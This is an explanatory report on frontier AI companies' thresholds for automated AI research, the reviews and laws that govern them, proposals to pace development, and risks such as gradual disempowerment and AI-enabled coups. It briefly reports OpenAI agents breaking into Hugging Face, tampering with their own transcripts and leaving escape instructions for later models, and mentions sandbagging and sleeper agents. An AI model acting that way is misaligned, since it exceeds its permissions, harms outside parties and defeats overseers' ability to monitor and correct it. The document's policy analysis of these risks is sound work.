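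Version 3.0 described the standard as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' output, so in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in overall capabilities. Anthropic has also changed the baseline, and under version 3.4 it compares progress with the fastest pace that lasted for at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

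Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic promises to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers (it had launched these by April 2026);
- keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or models;
- test its models' alignment systematically, including by looking inside the network;
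- get its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish its findings in a risk report that at least one independent expert reviews.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a state-backed team nor an insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, because it argues that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It would delay its own development to meet the standard if it had a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. With OpenAI and Google DeepMind so close, that condition will rarely hold.

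Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organization GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it worries that other companies will use the end of this commitment as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic's new risk reports partly make up for the lost commitment. The company now publishes one every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, and must analyze an unreleased model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

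### OpenAI

In the 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated AI research as one part of model autonomy and rated each category of risk from low to critical. When it rewrote the framework in April 2025, it dropped the low and medium levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and made "AI self-improvement" one of three categories with thresholds, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

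To become one of these categories, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Self-replication, which had shared the autonomy heading with AI research, didn't qualify. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI moved it to a list of risks it doesn't yet understand or can't test for well enough. The list also includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Persuasion was a category in the 2023 draft but no longer has thresholds.

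OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or by a jump between model generations, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). That faster pace would have to be sustained for several months.

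OpenAI's Critical level requires much faster progress than Anthropic's threshold. If a model generation took 20 weeks in 2024, doubling the pace to meet Anthropic's threshold would cut it to ten weeks, but OpenAI's level requires four. Even a 3x speedup, the top of METR's range for the current acceleration at Anthropic, would fall well short of that.

OpenAI tightens security while it develops a model at the High level, and does not release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards in place during development. If a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do.

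The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines these safeguards or explains what would make a research scientist "superhuman". It also reports that no outside organization tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although several tested it for biological and cyber risks and one for sandbagging. It argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses the line, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer.

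When OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, it restricted the model's internal use. If it took the same approach to self-improvement, the burden would be on the company to show that its models are below the threshold.

For now that burden would be light at the Critical level, because people still set OpenAI's research priorities. The High level is harder to judge. OpenAI calls its current system an "automated research intern", which sounds more junior than a mid-career engineer. But its agents run for about three workdays for every day a person works, and one person can direct several of them. OpenAI doesn't specify how many fast but unreliable agents would equal one good engineer.

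OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices meet new legal requirements. The company said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind

When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, its thresholds, called critical capability levels, already included two for machine-learning research. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast. It would reach the higher one if it could automate the whole research process for a fraction of what people cost.

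METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, covers version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. This version still has both a speed-up test, for AI that people have used to accelerate AI development substantially beyond its historical rate, and a replacement test, for AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI at a similar cost. Google DeepMind replaced its earlier example of a 3x speed-up with the word "substantially". A vaguer threshold is easier to defend when measurements are poor, but it leaves the company to decide what counts.

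In version 3.0, the company also extended its safety reviews from public releases to large internal deployments of models that reach its machine-learning research levels, and it added misalignment thresholds.

| Company | Replacement test | Speed-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | AI capabilities improve twice as fast |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
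| Google DeepMind | Any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

### Companies without a threshold

METR found that six of the twelve companies covered automated AI research: these three, plus Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Microsoft treats this research as part of a broader category, advanced autonomy.

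The other six were Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver and G42. Meta listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, listed biological threats and hacking. Naver, a South Korean company, and Elon Musk's xAI covered loss of control in general, which could include an AI system that improves itself, but neither made automated research a separate category. The comparison dates from December 2025, and the companies may have changed their policies since. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

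A company's safety framework can cover automated AI research and still protect poorly against its risks. METR reported that Amazon set conditions for stopping the release of a model but none for stopping its development. Conditions on release do little about a model that speeds up research inside the company without being released.

### The sixteen-person survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was the first under its new policy, and METR reviewed the section on automated research. Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument started from the old threshold, on the grounds that a model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't replace a whole research staff.

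Opus 4.6 had already scored near the top on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have been the same whether everyone put the chance at 45% or 1%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that it would help Anthropic decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have nudged people towards a low answer.

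Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted only these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it read only summaries of the conversations. It also found that Anthropic had miscounted by reporting that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, when one of the five had never directly answered the question again. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

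METR also criticized the argument itself, because ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had reported some evidence on the pace of model improvement, but its main argument did not address this possibility, even though its new policy counts a speed-up as enough to cross the threshold. METR also wanted a reason to believe that AI research would become automated before weapons research or hacking, since Anthropic used AI research as an early sign for those fields.

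In May 2026, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use would not exist for a model that a company does not release.

The review also came late. METR began the official review on March 6 and sent Anthropic the finished versions on April 27, after the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had come out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR recommended a larger survey that let staff give any percentage, and better early indicators, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

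### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

*Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Anthropic system card, reports that the company judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model beat the best human results on every automated research task in Anthropic's tests, so those tests could no longer show how far it was from the threshold. The company again surveyed its staff, this time 18 people.

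In its August risk report, which covers its models as of July 15, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. The company said the threshold was not met, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The report also revealed Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model and which the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.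 Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and gave it fewer general skills. If so, a general index will understate the abilities of the models that matter most for this threshold.

METR reviewed the August report, with access to the private version, as part of its longer study of Anthropic. In November it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because a company can double its pace while its models are still too weak or too well supervised to cause a catastrophe. METR had more freedom than in the spring, because Anthropic could remove non-public information but not block the review.

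*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three Anthropic documents from around this time. In one amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes that model as below the threshold, with some uncertainty. In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

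Zinner notes that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's policy also allows for this, since expecting a doubling is enough. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to slow down only if it is sure that it is well ahead of its competitors. It also requires outside review of any risk report that covers such models and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk.

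### Why a speed-up is hard to measure

If AI clearly fails at one essential job in a research team, it can't replace the team, and that settles a replacement test. A speed-up test needs more than a single result, because nobody can observe the progress the company would have made without AI.

Whether the rate of progress appears to have doubled can depend on the baseline. Epoch AI's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI did very little of the research. Measured against 2018–2024, the baseline in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the rate of progress might have come close to doubling for reasons unrelated to automation. Version 3.4 avoids this problem by using a more recent baseline, but that requires deciding when AI's help became significant. METR's baseline period ran until October 2025, and Anthropic's staff had Claude Code for the last eight months of it. If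 AI was speeding up research by then, the baseline is too high and the true speed-up is larger than METR's estimate.

People also disagree about how to convert faster researchers into faster progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March would make progress 2.1 times as fast. Under Cotra's model, methods would improve twice as fast, but the half of progress that comes from larger training runs would not speed up, so overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic would therefore be above the threshold under Greenblatt's formula but below it under Cotra's model.

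The company then has to decide how much of any speed-up comes from AI rather than extra chips or staff. Its policy requires only that automation be a "plausible" and "substantial" cause, and reasonable people can disagree about what meets those standards.

Kinniment and colleagues found that research abilities are getting harder to measure, and a trend takes several models to show up. METR estimates that the current speed-up at Anthropic is between 1.3x and 3x, a range that spans the threshold, so waiting for a clear answer could mean waiting until progress is far past double its old rate. Anthropic can act earlier on a forecast, but a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

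Mowshowitz expects companies to follow their own judgment of a model's danger over the literal wording of their thresholds. He thinks a company would change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crossed it but seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it hadn't. He wants companies to honor thresholds even when they believe a case shouldn't count, because he thinks a commitment is worth little if companies abandon it under pressure.

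Anthropic's record supports both sides. The company dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after writing that it could hardly rule out any longer that the threshold had been met. But in November it declared the new threshold met, even though METR's range would have let it keep arguing otherwise. A company about to sell shares also has reasons to lean either way, since investors may like fast progress but dislike the restrictions that come with it.

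Outside review can reduce the company's influence over the verdict. Under version 3.4, an outside reviewer sees the whole risk report except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold. The reviewer may publish any concerns about the report, but not confidential details.

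## How has the focus shaped laws and plans to slow AI development?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so its thresholds bind it only as long as it accepts them. Laws are harder to escape. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI, and the European Union's obligations for such models, adopted in 2024, began to apply. But lawmakers designed these rules mostly for products that reach the public. In 2026, the debate turned to whether governments should be able to slow automated research, and many of the proposals came from people who work at AI companies.

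### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

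SB 53 covers internal deployment only as a source of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example because a model evades its developer's control. A company that doubles the speed of its research does not have to report the speedup unless it also thinks the extra speed creates a material risk of such an incident.

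The duty to report incidents, usually within 15 days, is narrow too. Losing control of a model counts if someone dies or is hurt. Deception counts if a model uses it to defeat its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such behavior. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this incident qualifies.

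New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's AI Act has a code of practice that explains how to comply, and companies that choose to sign it agree to assess and reduce a set of severe risks, including loss of control. But the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models generally begin when a company puts a model on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes at its start), these duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption might or might not cover a model that writes the training code for next year's chatbot.

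### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues found that these laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must report, and they want governments to say which figures are required. Alan Chan and a smaller team had already proposed 14 candidate indicators, in four groups, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026).

| Group | Indicators |
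|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks; how often a company's monitoring catches an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given level of performance |
| Surveys | Staff reports of how they use AI and how much it helps; the role of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as which model to train |
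| Operations | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-made work with defects, by how closely people checked it; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organization | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing power as a share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Several of these indicators are meant to track what the team calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and give people more time to check work. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and people who no longer write code may stop understanding it.

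Each indicator is ambiguous on its own. Computing power could take a larger share of research spending because agents are replacing staff, or because chips have become more expensive. Chan and Padarath's team therefore want companies to read the indicators together. For example, it would be alarming if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-made work were rising.

The most revealing figures tend to be the hardest to collect. Companies already test for misaligned behavior and could easily list what their agents may do without approval. Finding defects in past AI-made work takes the most effort but measures the oversight gap directly. Some figures are also commercially sensitive, so the March paper recommends that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Good candidates for confidential collection include the division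 of computing power and the number of subversion incidents.

### What governments could do with the information

In September, Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments, the first of which is to get better information. Companies would report how far automation has gone, what is holding progress back, and how they decide to use a new model more widely inside the company. Governments could go further and have independent testers examine models before internal use, or place inspectors inside companies. The United States already has resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and federal examiners at large banks.

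The second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. A government could make continued development depend on adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may grow in a given period. It could require companies to test research agents on networks with no outside connection, which might have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. It could also work with data center operators to prepare to pause particular research workloads in an emergency. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favored one.

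The third priority is to prepare society for faster change, because some defenses can't speed up with AI. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to make, ship and give every dose of a vaccine, so defenders could still fall behind if AI speeds up the design of both. The preparations include emergency plans, better medical countermeasures and safeguards on how governments use AI. Most of these would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. The second priority has drawn most of this year's argument.

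### From an option to pause to an actual pause

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. It argued that full recursive self-improvement might make it easier for people to lose control of AI systems, which would make securing and monitoring them much more important. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked for mandatory testing that would go further than President Trump's executive order on AI. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Automated research was not among the dangers that companies promised the White House in 2023 they would test for.

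The timing made some people suspicious. Scientific American noted that the call came days after Anthropic confidentially filed for a share sale, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Another skeptic doubted that rivals would cooperate and said Elon Musk would never slow down.

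In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One model also reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape OpenAI's containment, though the content of those instructions is unclear. This is a small example of a broader fear that one generation of AI will help the next evade people. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, a length it chose itself. The pause covered only its newest models intended for release, so it may have missed the models that OpenAI keeps for its own research, which matter most for automating AI research.

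In the same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted ways to check and enforce a slowdown to be ready in advance, because companies and countries would not trust each other to slow down without them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

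### A slowdown with conditions

In August, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, examined the letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper breaks the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the option to pace it is a good response. Fist and Khan's team found some evidence for the first. The other two rest mainly on qualitative arguments, and the letter gives no specific justification for any of the three. At the time, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its models had begun improving faster, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. METR's November assessment has since strengthened the case that Anthropic sped up, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous that is.

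Their own version of pacing is conditional. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to running existing models for customers, building new applications, or making automated research safer and society more resilient. For example, a company whose agents were redesigning its training methods faster than anyone could check might give some of its chips to drug discovery for a while.

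This is easier to defend than a general slowdown, because it imposes no burden if the danger never appears. It also answers the fear that pacing means stagnation, since AI could still improve much faster than it does now, as long as a jump as large as Claude Mythos didn't come every day. But it would be hard to tell when the threshold had been met. Anthropic needed months of disputed evidence to decide whether it had met its own, and a government would have less information. Moving chips to customers also brings in revenue that can buy more chips, so it might delay the risky research without reducing it.

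Fist and colleagues also make 23 recommendations for the near term, chosen to be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The center and industry would develop ways to verify what a data center is used for, and would build a data center that outsiders could check completely. Fist and colleagues also worry that, without preparation, a frightened public might push politicians into crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centers.

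### Amodei's waiting period

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development, not just have the option to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that safety work needed time to keep up. Leaders of other large AI companies backed the call within days, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Musk was one of them, though he may not slow down in practice.

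The proposal became more concrete on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
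- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Government and industry would control the overall pace of progress.

The speed limit is the part aimed most directly at automated research. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

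Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and the wait may get longer. It applies only to research on making future models more capable, so Anthropic's safety researchers could use a new model first. That gives them a small head start of the kind Carlsmith wants, though much research serves both safety and capabilities, and Anthropic would have to decide how to classify it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards.

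A waiting period would delay superintelligence less than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

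A simplified example shows why. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. During a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model do as much as they would have done in 40 days with the new one, so they lose only 20 days. Over six generations, they lose 120 days. The loss would be larger if each model improved much more on the last, which is also when a delay would be most useful.

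Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, the waiting period alone would add far less time than that. This result depends on a model whose forecasts have changed a lot in a year, but the basic reason for it would hold in most models of this kind. The rest of the delay would have to come from the fifth element, control over the overall pace, which is the least specific of the five.

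The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about Amodei's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate. Even if superintelligence were six generations away, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, and research would continue throughout.

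Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay, which suggests that good choices can make the risks very small. But he thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

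Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two sides therefore disagree less about how dangerous a careless race would be than about how quickly alignment research will succeed.

### Limits based on prediction

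On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. Such limits require a way to measure capabilities, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure called perplexity.

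A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity shows how surprised it was, on average, by the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n correct tokens. Suppose that a model gave four correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower number means better prediction. It is quick to calculate and, unlike METR's time horizon, doesn't require people to keep inventing and timing longer tasks.

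Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

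This last objection is serious, because reasoning models and coding agents owe much of their progress to reinforcement learning. A company could stay under the limit and still build a far better automated researcher. Pachocki has also warned that heavy training on difficult goals can teach a model to bend its principles, so the limit could lead companies to do more of the kind of training that worries him. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, including tests of what a model can do.

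### Regulatory capture and the cost of delay

The most prominent opponent is David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI. In September, Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he challenged the companies by saying they don't need the government's permission if they want to slow down.

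Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down alone, up to a point. But Amodei calls a six-week wait "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A much longer wait could let the least careful company set the pace, as Anthropic argues in its own policy. The companies also can't just agree among themselves to hold back, because they would risk breaking antitrust law. Sacks's argument works better as a test of sincerity, since companies that ask for a slowdown but take no step towards one deserve suspicion.

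Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off the September debate, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's new plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The suspicion that AI companies seek regulation for their own benefit is not limited to the Trump administration. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies want to block new competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

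The charge that safety rules favor the leading companies fits some rules better than others. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost money, which a company the size of Anthropic can afford more easily than a start-up approaching the frontier. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. The waiting period would work against the leader if Congress copied Anthropic's version, which covers only models that advance the frontier, because companies catching up would not have to wait. A limit on total capability could favor the leaders by stopping anyone from overtaking them.

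A company's motive also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Of these proposals, Chan and colleagues' reporting requirements are the least open to the charge of regulatory capture, because they would let outsiders check the companies' claims about their own speed.

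A stronger objection is that if AI can bring forward cures and economic growth, every month of slowdown also harms people. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and colleagues reply that slowing one kind of research need not slow innovation as a whole, because companies could use the same chips and people to spread the benefits of existing models. They add that rapid progress may not last unless companies and governments reduce the risks.

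The harm from a delay depends on its length. Gould and Bostock's figures imply that a 60-day wait would put off the benefits of superintelligence by about four months, so the proposal that Häggström finds far too weak would also do fairly little harm. The many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary would do much more harm, and are worth it only if the risk they remove is large and alignment researchers use the time well.

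## Which other risks do critics say the focus neglects?

Most of the plans to slow AI development target the process by which AI systems improve their successors. Several critics think people could suffer serious harm, or lose control of their societies, even if companies kept that process slow and safe. Some want more attention for other ways AI could cause large-scale harm. Others go further and say that talk of self-improving AI distracts people from other problems.

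### Losing influence without a sudden jump

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of the future even if AI improved in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and companies and governments need human workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers, so they can't ignore what people want for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering but is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

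Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to workers for more than a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and customers can buy it because they earn wages too. If AI did all of those jobs, including the customers', there would be much less economic reason to supply the coffee.

Competition would push companies to hand work over to AI systems. These systems are cheap to copy, don't tire and aren't subject to minimum wages or payroll taxes, so a company that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Governments would face similar pressure from rival countries. States that live on oil revenue can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and a state that lived on the profits of AI companies might behave the same way. Human soldiers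 and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government dares to do, and automated forces would remove that limit.

Taxing the profits to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but have little say in what happens. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because every system could do its own job properly while society drifted away from what people want.

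*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The process would take time, which people could use to interrupt it. For example, people who had lost their jobs might vote to restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. That would make resistance harder, but governments did eventually restrict tobacco.

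### Seizure of power by a small group

Nobody has to intend the outcome in the gradual scenario. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the risk that a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company deliberately uses AI to take over a country. Davidson calls this risk comparable in importance to a takeover by AI itself, but much more neglected.

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to help. A leader with advanced AI could replace them with systems that obey only that leader. Someone could also train AI systems to seem law-abiding while secretly serving one person, and researchers have built "sleeper agents" that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Or a few people could keep the best systems for designing weapons, hacking and planning to themselves. Someone attempting a coup might not need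 to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

Ordinary alignment research doesn't solve the problem of AI-enabled coups, because an AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is what someone planning a coup needs. Many of the safeguards against misalignment and coups overlap, though. Audits for hidden goals could also find secret loyalties, and good security would stop insiders from tampering with training.

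A reader of the report objected that preventing coups could do more harm than good. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and rule out an AI takeover, which would destroy all of it, then a coup is better than no coup for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10%. Defenders of the report replied that a coup leader would have to trust AI systems with enormous power, which misaligned systems could easily use to take over themselves. If the systems handed the power back, they were probably well aligned, so the risk of an AI takeover was low anyway. The objection therefore applies only to measures against coups that make an AI takeover more likely, and most of the proposed safeguards reduce both risks.

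The report's scenarios also depend heavily on automated AI research. A company that automated its research could pull far ahead of its rivals and would no longer need staff who might expose a plot. Each generation of AI could pass a hidden loyalty to the next. In the report's fictional example, the head of an American government project replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build loyalty to him into every later system, including the military's. The argument extends the focus on automated research more than it offers an alternative, because it adds the danger from people who control the automated researchers to the danger from the researchers themselves. Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, which lists the erosion of checks on power among its main dangers.

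### Misuse by outsiders

A terrorist or criminal could use any model that is good enough and has weak safeguards, even if it isn't the most advanced. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap holds, even perfect safeguards at the leading companies would delay access to a similar model without safeguards by only about four months.

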